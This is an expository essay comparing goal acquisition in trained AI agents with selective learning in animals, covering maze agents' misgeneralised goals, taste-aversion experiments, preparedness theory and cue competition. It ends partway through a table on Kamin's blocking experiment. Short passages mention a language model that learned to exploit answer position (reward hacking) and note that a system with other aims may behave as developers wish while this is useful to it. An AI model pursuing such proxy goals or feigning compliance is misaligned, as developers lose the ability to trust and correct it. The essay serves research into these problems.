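# Why some goals are easier for trained agents to acquire than others

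## What it means for a goal to be easy to acquire

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Most capable agents get their behaviour from training, in which developers score what the program does and an automatic procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores largely determine what the agent does in the situations that training covers, but usually not what it does elsewhere, because many different goals would have led to the same high-scoring behaviour. Some of those goals turn up in trained agents much more often than others, and researchers only partly understand why. Psychologists encountered a similar puzzle decades earlier in animals that learn some associations quickly and others hardly at all.

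Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a maze. For one agent, the object was a red cross. Each episode placed the agent in a new eight-by-eight maze, which it saw as an image and moved through one cell at a time. Reaching the cross gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode. Every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and the episode ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't reached the cross. The maze contained no other red objects or crosses, so agents that go to anything red, to any cross, or only to red crosses would all take the same paths and earn the same full reward.

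### How training changes a network

The agent's moves come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The network takes in numbers describing the picture and outputs four numbers that set the probability of each direction. The operations contain adjustable constants called weights. Brown and Young's network has 4.8 million of them, and they start at random values, so the untrained agent wanders.

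Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting weights. For each weight, calculus gives a slope: how much some measure of error would grow or shrink if that weight rose slightly. The procedure nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. For a network that labels photographs, the error is the mismatch between its answer and a label that a person supplied. Nobody supplies the correct move in a maze. Reinforcement learning gets around this by letting the agent try moves, partly at random, and then making the moves that turned out well more probable. In its simplest form the change to the weights θ is

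Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move *a* on seeing picture *s*, A is how much better things went than expected, and η is a small step size. Brown and Young used a refinement of this called proximal policy optimization, which limits how far any one update can shift the agent's behaviour, and ran it for 3 million steps of play.

Reward enters the formula only through A, a single number that scales the step, and the formula has no term for "red" or "cross". If weights that respond to redness and weights that respond to the cross shape both helped produce a good move, the update strengthens both. Turner (2022) concludes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, for this family of algorithms, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects if the rewarded object is the only red one.

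Turner also predicts that agents will mostly not come to pursue reward itself, which is more contestable. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later essay on the same question, lists reward-seeking among several motivations that would all earn the maximum reward. The disagreement is about which motivation agents end up with; in both essays, high reward is compatible with many of them.

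The same thing can happen with language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always in position A. The model learned to pursue the position even though the reward was correct for every question.

### Why the data leave the rule open

The maze reduces to a small table. Training fills in the first row only.

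| Object | Result in training | "Go to red" | "Go to crosses" | "Go to red crosses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | reward | go | go | go |
| Red diamond | never met | go | ignore | ignore |
| Black cross | never met | ignore | go | ignore |
| Black diamond | never met | ignore | ignore | ignore |

There are 16 ways to write "go" or "ignore" against four objects. One filled row leaves eight of them possible, including "go to everything". Brown and Young later tested their agents on 24 objects, where one filled row leaves 2²³ possible rules, or about 8.4 million. More data does help. If the training mazes also contain a worthless black cross, "go to crosses" wastes steps, so training works against it, but not against "go to red". A finite set of examples cannot determine what a rule does outside the set, and an experimenter who had covered every colour and shape would still not have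 covered every size, position and background.

When several solutions fit the data, something besides the data must determine which one the learner prefers. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another "other than strict consistency with ...". This is now usually called inductive bias.

A bias can make a learner prefer some solutions without ruling out others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias and gives a simple example. A learner fits some points with a long polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … , with a penalty on the size of each coefficient that is steeper for higher powers. If the points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the learner settles on the line because it has the lowest penalty. If the points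 follow a curve, the learner can still fit it. Similarly, a network in the red-cross maze can represent many of the rules in the table but favors some of them. Nobody specified this preference, however. It comes from the network's layout, starting weights and update procedure, and people mostly have to discover it by experiment.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical examination of a proposed universal method of prediction, concludes that every learning method, including deep networks, needs restrictive assumptions. Wilson argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary, but the two views conflict less than they seem to, because a soft preference rules nothing out but still favors some rules over others.

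*The behavioral selection model* compares all this to Bayesian updating, in which one starts from prior probabilities and revises them by how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. For two candidate goals g₁ and g₂ and training data D,

P(g₁ | D) / P(g₂ | D) = [P(D | g₁) / P(D | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

When both goals produce the same rewarded behaviour, the first bracket equals 1 and only the prior determines which goal is favoured. The comparison is loose, since nobody can read a network's prior off its weights, but it shows that inductive bias can also matter when the goals earn slightly different rewards. Training rarely maximises reward fully, so a learner can still acquire the goal that earns slightly less if its bias favours that goal strongly enough.

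### Goals as choices

The most workable test of which goal an agent acquired is behavioural. An agent's goal is what its choices reliably bring about, including in situations its training did not cover. We can test the red-cross agent by giving it the choices in the table rows that training left blank, such as a red diamond in one corner and a black cross in another.

Brown and Young did this for all 276 pairs of their 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first, if it reached either. The red-cross agent strongly preferred crosses to red things. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. The colour, the reward and the type of network were the same for both agents. Each agent came from a single training run, so this contrast may be partly due to chance, although the agents as a group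 also tended to favour shape over colour.

Brown and Young tested whether choices like these were consistent. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This much consistency, which training did not require, is the main reason for using the word "goal".

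Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward function or if it is executing a fixed policy. If the first hypothesis explains the path better but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralized its goal and is competently pursuing the wrong one, often called a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the risk to proxies that favour much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour afterwards.

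The behavioural definition leaves a good deal out. An agent that never reaches the black cross may be indifferent to it or may just be bad at mazes. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing performance with ability:

goal-directedness = (actual − baseline) / (achievable − baseline)

Here the baseline is the score an agent would get without using its abilities, and the "achievable" score is what it would get by using them fully. If the baseline is 0.2, the achievable score is 0.6, and the agent scores 0.5, its goal-directedness on that task is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.75, even if a stronger agent scores much higher than 0.5.

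A harder objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that we can only measure how well some model of the agent fits. This seems right, but it is less of a problem for comparing named candidates. For example, "go to crosses" describes the red-cross agent better than "go to red" does. We can't tell whether the agent seeks crosses or anything with diagonal arms until somebody tests it with an object that fits only one of these descriptions.

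Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its future choices, because those also depend on its beliefs about how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this with an imaginary medical system that picks one of two treatments to maximise a known outcome. They construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observable in training. If patients are then given a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the first treatment is better under one model (average scores of 0.8 and 0.2) and the second is better under the other (0.4 and 0.8). Observers who had watched every decision in training could not say which treatment the system would pick. An odd choice in a new situation can therefore come from an odd belief rather than an odd goal. This is mostly not a problem in the red-cross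 maze, where the agent sees the whole maze and its moves work as before, but it will be in richer settings.

An agent's choices also give no direct evidence of what happens inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model navigating a grid. They could decode a coarse map from its internal activity, including the positions of the agent and the target, as well as plans several moves long. Two agents that make identical choices might have different internal maps and plans. They might also behave well for different reasons, since a system with other aims can act as its developers wish while that is useful to it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, adds that reasoning from selected behaviour omits how reflection might change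 an agent's motives.

### Three measures of ease

"Easy to acquire" can mean at least three things, and experiments on the subject do not all measure the same one.

How easy a goal is to acquire can be measured in three ways. The first is how fast the agent learns the goal when it is the only one rewarded. For crosses, this can be tested by rewarding crosses of every colour, scattering worthless red diamonds about, and counting the steps until the agent reliably finds the crosses. The second is which goal the agent learns when several would earn the reward, which is what the original red-cross training measures. The third is how well what the agent learned survives further training on something else.

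A goal that is easy to learn alone may not be the one an agent acquires when it could learn another instead. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on figures in which many small copies of one letter form a different large letter. The networks learned to name the large letter (the shape) at least as accurately as the small one (the texture), and one of the two network designs learned shape faster and from fewer examples. Yet when a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was shown pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, it chose shape in only 19.5% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture label.

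The two results are not directly comparable because they come from different training images, and the photographs themselves may favour texture, as Hermann and colleagues think. They raised the 19.5% to 62.2% by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping less and training longer. Which candidate is learned therefore depends on the training data as well as the learner.

A goal's ability to persist through later training can also differ from its ability to win out over other goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, and it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds that no longer earned it any reward. Another agent was trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses far less than an agent that had started on red crosses. The cross shape was the most influential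 feature in fresh networks, but it had little influence when it was introduced second, alongside a colour the agent could already use to find the reward. A claim that a goal is easy to acquire therefore needs to specify the network's training history.

### From associations to goals

Much of the evidence about ease of acquisition comes from animals that learned to connect a signal with an event and from image classifiers, and does not concern goals. A rat that refuses a flavour and a network that labels pictures by texture both show which signal controls a response. For a goal, one feature has to govern many different actions through the result they lead to. For example, an agent that prefers crosses moves left in one maze and up in the next, goes around walls it has never met, and ends up at the cross each time.

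Early evidence is mixed on whether ease carries over from the simpler cases. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over colour, as studies of image classifiers would suggest, but a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line usually followed colour. An association can also affect what an agent does without becoming its goal. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some of their grids with no door for it to open. Their language model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its moves off the best route were towards the key. It still reached the target in 98.9% of runs.

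## What animals learn easily and what they hardly learn at all

Conditioning is learning to associate one event with another. An animal encounters a cue, such as a tone, and then a consequence that matters to it, such as food or pain. After enough pairings it responds to the cue alone, as Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had regularly preceded food. Animals also learn which of their own actions bring a consequence. Psychologists usually study this with rats that press levers or pigeons that peck at keys.

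For decades, many learning theorists held that the same laws govern all of this learning. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this view general-process learning theory. If it is right, researchers can discover the laws in any convenient set-up, because it matters little which cue is paired with which consequence. Textbooks described the cue as arbitrary or neutral. The theory allowed for differences in strength. A rat might notice a loud tone sooner than a faint one, and learn more from a strong shock than a weak one. But the theory did not allow for a cue that works well with one consequence and badly with another.

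Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for amusement parks, had described many exceptions to the laws in 1961. Critics could attribute these exceptions to unusual species, but John Garcia's results came from ordinary laboratory rats.

### Garcia and Koelling's experiment

Garcia came to the question while studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. He and his colleagues found hardly any effects, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. The group suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When they flavoured the chamber water with saccharin, a sweetener, the rats drank far less.

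In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling tested whether taste had a special connection with illness. Thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered saccharin-flavoured water. Licking also set off a light and a noise, so the rats experienced the taste and the audiovisual cue together. The experimenters then made some rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the two cues separately, using sweet water without light or noise and unsweetened water with both.

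| Consequence in training | Aversion to the sweet taste | Aversion to the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | strong | weak |
| Shock | weak | strong |

As in the red-cross maze, the training left open which of the two cues the rats would learn about, and only testing the cues separately could show which one they had learned. Garcia and Koelling also varied the consequence, and found that the cue the rats learned about depended on it.

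Several journals rejected the paper, according to Garcia's sardonic address *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*. One reviewer objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. So the group ran the experiment again in another form, which *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) reports. Hungry rats ate food pellets that differed in either size or flavour, and then suffered either X-ray sickness or shock. Rats that became ill later ate less of the flavour they had eaten beforehand, but pellet size had no such effect. Shocked rats ate less of the pellet size they had eaten before the shock, but did not avoid the flavour.

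In this version, unlike the original, the rats experienced a pellet's size more passively than its taste. This flaw probably made little difference, because Domjan and Wilson found the same pattern in 1972 after presenting both kinds of cue passively.

### What a crossover rules out

An obvious reply to a strong taste aversion is that rats notice tastes more than lights, or that illness is a more powerful punishment than shock. Either could be true without producing the table above. Suppose that the strength of an aversion, V, depends on how noticeable the cue is (s) and how powerful the consequence is (u):

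V = s × u

If taste has an s of 0.8 and light an s of 0.2, and illness has a u of 1 and shock a u of 0.5, then the rats that became ill have aversions of 0.8 to taste and 0.2 to light, and the shocked rats have aversions of 0.4 and 0.1. The aversion to taste is four times as strong in both groups. Other values would change the size of the gap, but the cue with the higher s would still produce the stronger aversion in both groups. The same holds for any formula in which a more noticeable cue produces more learning whatever follows it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a formula for conditioning that the next section explains, has separate learning rates for cues and consequences, so it has the same limit.

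Garcia and Koelling's rats reversed the order. To reproduce this, the formula needs a term that belongs to the pair:

V = s × u × b(cue, consequence)

Here b is large for taste with illness and for light with shock, and small for taste with shock and light with illness. Researchers call this reversal a crossover or double dissociation, and showing it requires testing all four combinations. An experiment that pairs only tastes with illness cannot separate b from s and u, however large the effect it finds.

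People often overlook the table's symmetry. Domjan points out that textbooks present the result as a discovery about poisoning, although it is equally one about fear. If rats are especially ready to connect tastes with illness, they are also especially ready to connect sights and sounds with pain.

The small values of b need not be zero. Other researchers, working under quite different conditions, have taught rats to avoid a taste that came before shock. Garcia agrees that rats can use a flavour to avoid shock, although they rely more on its smell than on its taste. He thinks the flavour becomes a warning of shock, whereas after illness the rat seems to dislike the flavour itself, since it gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor.

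A crossover also doesn't explain why b differs between pairs. Illness builds up slowly inside the body, while shock is sudden and hits the skin. Rats may connect events that are alike in timing or location, which would still be a general principle. Garcia answers that researchers had varied the place and timing of shocks to imitate the course of an illness, and that the selectivity didn't change. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but it seems less decisive against similarity in general, since no shock to the skin feels much like nausea.

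The same distinction matters for trained networks. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to follow shape over colour, but all of them were rewarded only for reaching an object, so the results cover a single row of the table. Shape may have been easier for those networks to use whatever the task, which would be a difference in s. To show that a network has anything like b, we would need at least two tasks, with shape easier to learn about in one and colour easier in the other.

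### The missing control groups

Garcia and Koelling's experiment seriously lacked a comparison group, since every rat received a cue followed by a punishment. Without rats that received no such pairing, nobody could tell how much the rats would have drunk anyway, or whether illness alone might make rats wary of sweet water they had never associated with it. Psychologists call the second effect sensitization or pseudoconditioning. The animal responds more strongly to a cue because of something it has experienced, without having learned that the cue predicts anything.

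Domjan and Wilson's 1972 experiment supplied the missing baseline by including rats that got a harmless injection of salt water. It did not control for sensitization, because those rats were neither ill nor shocked. In 1975, M. E. Bitterman criticized the whole field in *Science* for its lack of proper controls, and Garcia and his colleagues replied in the same journal. Garcia pointed out that his 1955 radiation study had included groups that drank plain water before exposure, and that these rats had not developed an aversion to saccharin. But that study involved only tastes and illness, so it could not answer Bitterman's complaint about the crossover.

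In 1976 Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland described how sensitization might produce the whole pattern. Illness might make rats attend to tastes for a while, and shock might make them attend to sights and sounds. Over several trials, the illness or shock on one trial would then affect which cues the rats attended to on the next. This would produce a crossover even if rats connected every cue equally well with every consequence.

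Van Miller and Domjan found that the effect Rescorla and Holland had suggested is real but fades quickly. They let rats get used to a spout that set off either a light or a noise, shocked them, and then offered two spouts, one for each cue. The rats avoided the cue that was new to them if the shock came immediately before the test, but not if it came five minutes earlier. Lithium likewise put rats off a new saccharin solution 35 minutes after the injection, but not six hours after it. In a third experiment, which compared the two punishments directly, shock made rats wary of lights and noises but not of tastes, and illness did the reverse.

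Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment, also published in 1981, in which sensitization could not explain a crossover. Each rat had only one conditioning trial, so no earlier punishment could affect what it noticed on that trial. Every conditioned rat received both illness and shock before the test, and only the order differed.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Days 3–5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
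| 1 | light, then lithium | shock | chamber only | light test |
| 2 | light, then shock | lithium | chamber only | light test |
| 3 | light, then salt water | salt water | chamber only | light test |
| 4 | saccharin, then lithium | shock | chamber only | saccharin test |
| 5 | saccharin, then shock | lithium | chamber only | saccharin test |
| 6 | saccharin, then salt water | salt water | chamber only | saccharin test |

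The "chamber only" days were meant to remove any fear of the chamber itself. On day 6, each rat chose between a spout that produced its cue and a spout that gave plain water. Group 2 almost completely avoided the light, and group 4 almost completely avoided the saccharin. Groups 1 and 5 showed no sign of learning anything about their cues.

By the time of the test, groups 1 and 2 had experienced the same light, illness and shock, but they differed in which event had followed the light. The last punishment was four days before the test, and the sensitization effects had lasted much less time than that. Sensitization therefore can't explain why only group 2 avoided the light. The same comparison works for groups 4 and 5.

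Garcia and Koelling had trained rats with both cues at once, so the taste might have kept the rats that became ill from learning about the light. Miller and Domjan trained each rat with one cue. Their crossover result shows that rats learn some pairs of cue and outcome more readily than others even when the experimenters present only one cue.

Garcia thought the debate over sensitization mattered little. If illness makes rats suspicious of new tastes but not of new lights, he argued, then rats have the same selective bias whether or not they tasted something before the illness. This is a fair point about the bias, and it fits Miller and Domjan's findings. But an effect that disappears within minutes or hours could hardly explain a lasting aversion, and Garcia reported taste aversions that were just as strong in rats first tested a month after the illness.

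The rats might still have learned all four pairs. A shocked rat, for example, might have connected sweetness with pain but shown it in some way other than drinking less. Miller tested this in 1984 by removing the spout and recording how much time the rats spent near its old location. Rats that had been ill avoided the place if the spout had given them saccharin but not if it had set off the light, and shocked rats did the opposite. In another experiment, he delivered saccharin straight into the mouth through a tube and played noise through a speaker, so that neither depended on anything the rat did. Rats trained with shock froze when they heard the noise, and rats trained with illness gaped and shook their heads at the taste. The other combinations produced neither reaction.

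A failure to recall what was learned is harder to rule out. In some other cases, animals that seemed to have learned nothing responded after a brief reminder of the cue or the consequence, which suggests that they had learned after all. The safer conclusion is therefore that rats learn or recall some pairs much better than others, not that they cannot learn the rest.

### Newborn rats

T. J. Testa objected in 1974 that the selectivity seen in the laboratory could come from experience rather than inheritance. An adult rat has eaten thousands of meals, and each gave it some experience of tastes followed by feelings in the gut. Sights and sounds were probably better guides than tastes to what was about to touch its skin. The rat could have learned from this which kinds of event go together.

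A direct test would be to raise rats in a world where every cue is equally likely to precede every consequence, but that would be very difficult. Domjan and his colleagues instead tested five-day-old rat pups, which had little experience. Pups that age can't see or hear yet, so the experimenters replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard. For the taste, they squirted saccharin into the pups' mouths. Some pups then received lithium and others a shock to the skin. The experimenters measured aversion by how much saccharin a pup swallowed and how long it stayed on the cardboard when the other half of the floor was terrycloth.

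Illness made rat pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found much the same in one-day-old pups. These newborns learned the taste aversion only if the injection that made them ill came straight after the taste, so the selectivity doesn't depend on the adult rat's ability to learn over long delays.

The results make it unlikely that a rat needs long experience of meals and injuries to show this bias. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation, although experience in the womb remains a possible one. The newborn experiments are weaker evidence about what kind of bias is inherited. Cardboard and shock both act on the skin, while saccharin and lithium both involve eating and its effects. The crossover could therefore come from a general readiness to connect events within the same bodily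 system or from a specific readiness for each pair.

This evidence is thinner than its fame suggests. Researchers have published about three thousand reports of learned taste aversions, but Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies of this effect with all four combinations. Two came from Garcia's group and five from Domjan's own, and only Domjan's laboratory worked through the control problems. He thinks the effect has been neglected because biologists who study feeding are interested in poisons and those who study defence are interested in predators, so neither group has much reason to put illness and shock in the same experiment. Rescorla wrote in 1988 that later work had firmly established the effect, but Bitterman was still unconvinced in 2006 and called some of the procedures terribly crude.

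### Rats, quail and other birds

If inheritance shapes these biases, animals that find food in different ways should differ in what they learn easily. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral tested this in 1971 with rats, which feed largely at night and depend heavily on smell and taste, and bobwhite quail, which look for seeds by day. The animals drank water that was both blue and sour, and a drug made them ill about half an hour later. The experimenters then tested them with blue water and sour water separately.

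The rats avoided sour water but drank the blue. The quail avoided both, the blue more strongly than the sour. Both species had met the same cues and the same illness, so neither the colour nor the drug alone explains why colour was a poor cue for rats. But the experiment had no shocked animals, so it could not show a crossover of the kind Garcia and Koelling found, or whether the difference between species lies in s or in b. Quail may see blue water more clearly than rats do, or pay more attention to colour in general.

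Birds do not always learn about food by sight. Garcia describes Australian experiments in which poisoned pigeons learned poorly from the colour of blue water but well from the taste of salty water. In other experiments, hawks ate a black mouse and were then made ill with an injection. They later refused both black and white mice, so they had not used colour as a guide. When the black mouse also tasted different, the hawks retreated from the next black mouse on sight and readily ate white ones. What an animal can learn about a colour therefore depends on its species and on the other cues present at the time.

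### Seligman's continuum

The psychologist Martin Seligman developed these findings into a theory in 1970. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) describes his own experience of this kind of learning. One evening in 1966 he ate steak with béarnaise sauce, and about six hours later he began to vomit. From then on the sauce tasted foul to him, though the steak did not, and he developed no dislike of the white plates. He learned that stomach flu was going around and that the sauce probably hadn't made him ill, but he still had the aversion 13 years later.

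Seligman proposed that associations lie on a continuum, according to how well evolution has prepared an animal to learn them. An animal is prepared to learn some associations, unprepared for others, and contraprepared for the rest, which it learns only with great difficulty or not at all. A rat would be prepared to connect taste with illness and contraprepared to connect taste with shock. Seligman measured an association's place on the continuum by how much experience the animal needs before it reliably shows the learning. An association that takes one pairing to learn is near the prepared end, and one that takes hundreds is near the contraprepared end.

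He also claimed that the laws of learning might themselves change along the continuum. Prepared associations might form over longer delays, last longer and resist correction by what the learner knows, as his own aversion did. These properties don't follow from the difference in speed. The newborn rats had the selectivity without the tolerance for delay, so one property can occur without the other.

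If preparedness is measured only by speed of learning, saying that a rat learns quickly because it is prepared explains nothing. The theory's only content is its claim that animals evolved to be prepared for the associations that helped their ancestors. But it is easy to invent an evolutionary past that fits any result. If rats had turned out to connect lights with illness, somebody could have suggested that their ancestors ate glowing fungi.

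Seligman considered the article a failure, despite its hundreds of citations. He had hoped that researchers would look for differences in learning between species and ways of life. He wrote that most kept looking for similarities and cited him as a token acknowledgement of evolution.

### Human fear of snakes and spiders

Seligman also applied his theory to phobias. Many people fear snakes and spiders, while few fear cars or electrical sockets, which injure far more people in most rich countries. He proposed that humans are prepared to learn fears of things that endangered their ancestors.

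Arne Öhman and his colleagues in Sweden began testing this in the 1970s. They showed volunteers pictures of snakes or spiders, or of harmless things such as flowers and mushrooms, and followed some of the pictures with a mild shock. Electrodes on the skin measured sweating, which increases with alarm. In the early experiments, after the shocks stopped, people kept responding to the snakes and spiders for longer than to the flowers. Psychologists use the term "extinction" for the fading of a response after its consequence stops, so the claim was that fear of snakes resists extinction.

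Seligman defined ease of learning by how few trials an animal needs, but most of the argument about people's fear of snakes has concerned how long the fear lasts. Evidence that people acquire it in fewer trials was always weaker.

In a 2018 systematic review, Åhs and colleagues examined whether skin responses to snakes and spiders resist extinction more than responses to neutral pictures. Most of the experiments did not find this effect. Experiments on human fear conditioning therefore support preparedness much less strongly than its place in textbooks suggests.

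Even the positive results have other explanations. People already dislike snakes before the experiment starts, and many expect a shock to follow a snake before they have received any shocks. Lovibond, Siddle and Bond argued in 1993 that the threat of shock heightens responses to pictures people already find frightening, which is sensitization again. So a volunteer who keeps sweating at pictures of snakes may not have learned anything more durable about snakes.

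Experiments with monkeys avoid some of these problems. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videotapes of monkeys reacting with terror to laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had no earlier experience of snakes. They edited the tapes so that the same terror appeared to be a response either to a snake or to flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version came to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not come to fear flowers. Like one row of Garcia and Koelling's table, this result does not rule out the possibility that snakes are simply more striking to look at than flowers. Cook and Mineka also found that monkeys could learn about snakes and flowers equally well when the reward was food, which makes that explanation less convincing.

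### Evolving a readiness in fruit flies

All of these arguments work backwards from what an animal learns today to what its ancestors probably went through. The biologist Aimee Dunlap called such explanations "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking" in a report by her university, the University of Missouri–St. Louis. In a study published in 2014, she and David Stephens instead had fruit flies evolve under conditions the two had designed, then tested what the descendants could learn.

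The method is experimental evolution, which Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) distinguish from selective breeding in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, using the example of birds' beaks. A breeder who wants larger beaks mates the birds with the largest beaks. This shows that beak size can be inherited, but not what would make larger beaks evolve in nature. In experimental evolution, researchers give some populations large seeds and others small seeds, and let seed size determine which birds reproduce. If larger beaks evolve only in the populations given large seeds, seed size is a cause. Such experiments need animals that breed quickly. If each generation lasts two weeks, fifty generations take about two years.

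Dunlap and Stephens began with a model whose main quantity is reliability, meaning how well an experience with a cue predicts what that cue will bring next time. A simple case shows how reliability could favour one cue over another. Suppose a fly tastes two foods that differ in both smell and colour, and one contains a bitter chemical. Later it must choose between two foods again, this time to lay its eggs on. The smell that went with the bitter food marks the worse choice again 90% of the time, while the colour does so only 60% of the time. The fly leaves ten surviving offspring if it chooses well and four if it chooses badly.

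Flies that learn from smell: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 offspring on average

Flies that learn from colour: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 offspring on average

The ratio of smell-learners to colour-learners grows by a factor of about 1.24 in each generation. If the difference passed unchanged from parent to offspring, and each fly's luck were independent of the others', the ratio would grow by a factor of about 4,900 over 40 generations. A population that began with one smell-learner for every thousand colour-learners would then have almost five smell-learners for every colour-learner. Real differences in learning are inherited less exactly, so actual change would be slower, but a modest difference in reliability can still matter within the length of an experiment.

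For selection to favour learning, learners must also have more offspring than flies with a fixed preference. Suppose one of the foods is the better choice 80% of the time, whatever the fly has experienced. Flies born with a preference for it average 8.8 offspring, more than the colour-learners' 7.6 but fewer than the smell-learners' 9.4. Selection would then favour learning about smell and work against learning about colour. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) tested that trade-off separately in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the doctoral thesis in which Dunlap first presented this work. Over 30 generations, whether flies evolved to learn depended on the combination of how reliable their experience was and how constant the best choice was. Learning can also have drawbacks. Burnham and colleagues cite experiments in which flies that had evolved to learn better did worse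 when competing with other flies.

In the experiment on prepared learning, the researchers paired colours and odours with quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. They set how reliably each kind of cue predicted quinine independently of the other, and used every combination of settings. For some populations, odour was therefore a good guide to quinine and colour was not, while for others it was the opposite. All the populations could encounter the same colours, odours and quinine.

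After 40 generations, the flies' learning had changed in the direction the model predicted. Populations learned better about whichever cue, odour or colour, had been reliable in their environment. Where odour had been reliable and colour unreliable, selection had made the flies more sensitive to pairings of odour with quinine and less sensitive to pairings of colour with quinine.

This is the best evidence that a history of reliable pairings can produce a readiness to learn, because the researchers controlled that history. It doesn't fully reproduce Garcia and Koelling's result, because quinine was the only consequence used. The flies may have evolved to learn more about odours in general, rather than to connect odours with bitter food in particular. A test with another consequence, such as heat or shock, could show which. A laboratory that does this kind of research reports that it lost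 its evolved populations when the pandemic forced it to close (Cognition on the Wing, *experimental evolution of cognition*), so anyone who wanted to run the test would probably have to evolve new flies first.

The flies may not have needed a new learning mechanism. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes prepared learning as an adjustment of general mechanisms, in which evolution sets how quickly an animal strengthens or weakens different associations. In the earlier formula, selection would change only the values of s and b. If so, general-process theorists were partly right, because many animals could share one learning rule and still differ greatly in what they learn easily.

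A neural network that starts from random weights has no comparable history. The flies came to learn easily from cues that had been reliable for their ancestors, because flies that relied on poor cues left fewer offspring. Engineers keep the network designs that work well on their tests, which is a weak form of selection, but they seldom select a design for relying on the right cue when several would work. The cue a network learns most easily may therefore be unreliable outside its training, even if the cues a rat or a fly learns most easily usually served its ancestors well.

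## How cues compete during learning, in animals and in networks

What an animal learns about a cue depends partly on which other cues are present. Pavlov reported in 1927 that dogs trained with a strong and a weak signal together later responded to the strong one and ignored the weak one, although dogs could learn about the weak signal on its own. Psychologists call this overshadowing. It is a form of cue competition, in which learning about one cue reduces learning about another presented with it. Cues compete in a very similar way in neural networks, and the mathematics is the same in the simplest networks.

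Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured the effect in rats that pressed a bar for food. Now and then a light or a noise came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Rats that fear a cue stop pressing while it lasts, so Kamin calculated a suppression ratio:

ratio = B / (A + B)

Here B is the number of presses during the cue and A is the number in the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing completely.

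Some rats had 16 trials in which a light and an 80-decibel noise came on together before the shock. Their ratios were then 0.05 for the light alone and 0.25 for the noise alone, so they had learned about both. Kamin then lowered the noise to 50 decibels and gave new rats eight trials. Their ratios were 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, so they had learned almost nothing about the noise. Rats trained with the quiet noise alone did come to fear it, though more slowly than other rats came to fear the light.

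### Kamin's blocking experiment

Before he studied overshadowing, Kamin tested whether rats that already feared one cue would learn about a second cue presented with it. He used the light and the 80-decibel noise, which rats learn about at similar speeds.

| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| none | light and noise, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| noise, 16 trials | light and noise, 8 trials | 0.45 |
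| noise, 24 trials | none | 0.44 |
| light and noise, 8 trials | noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |

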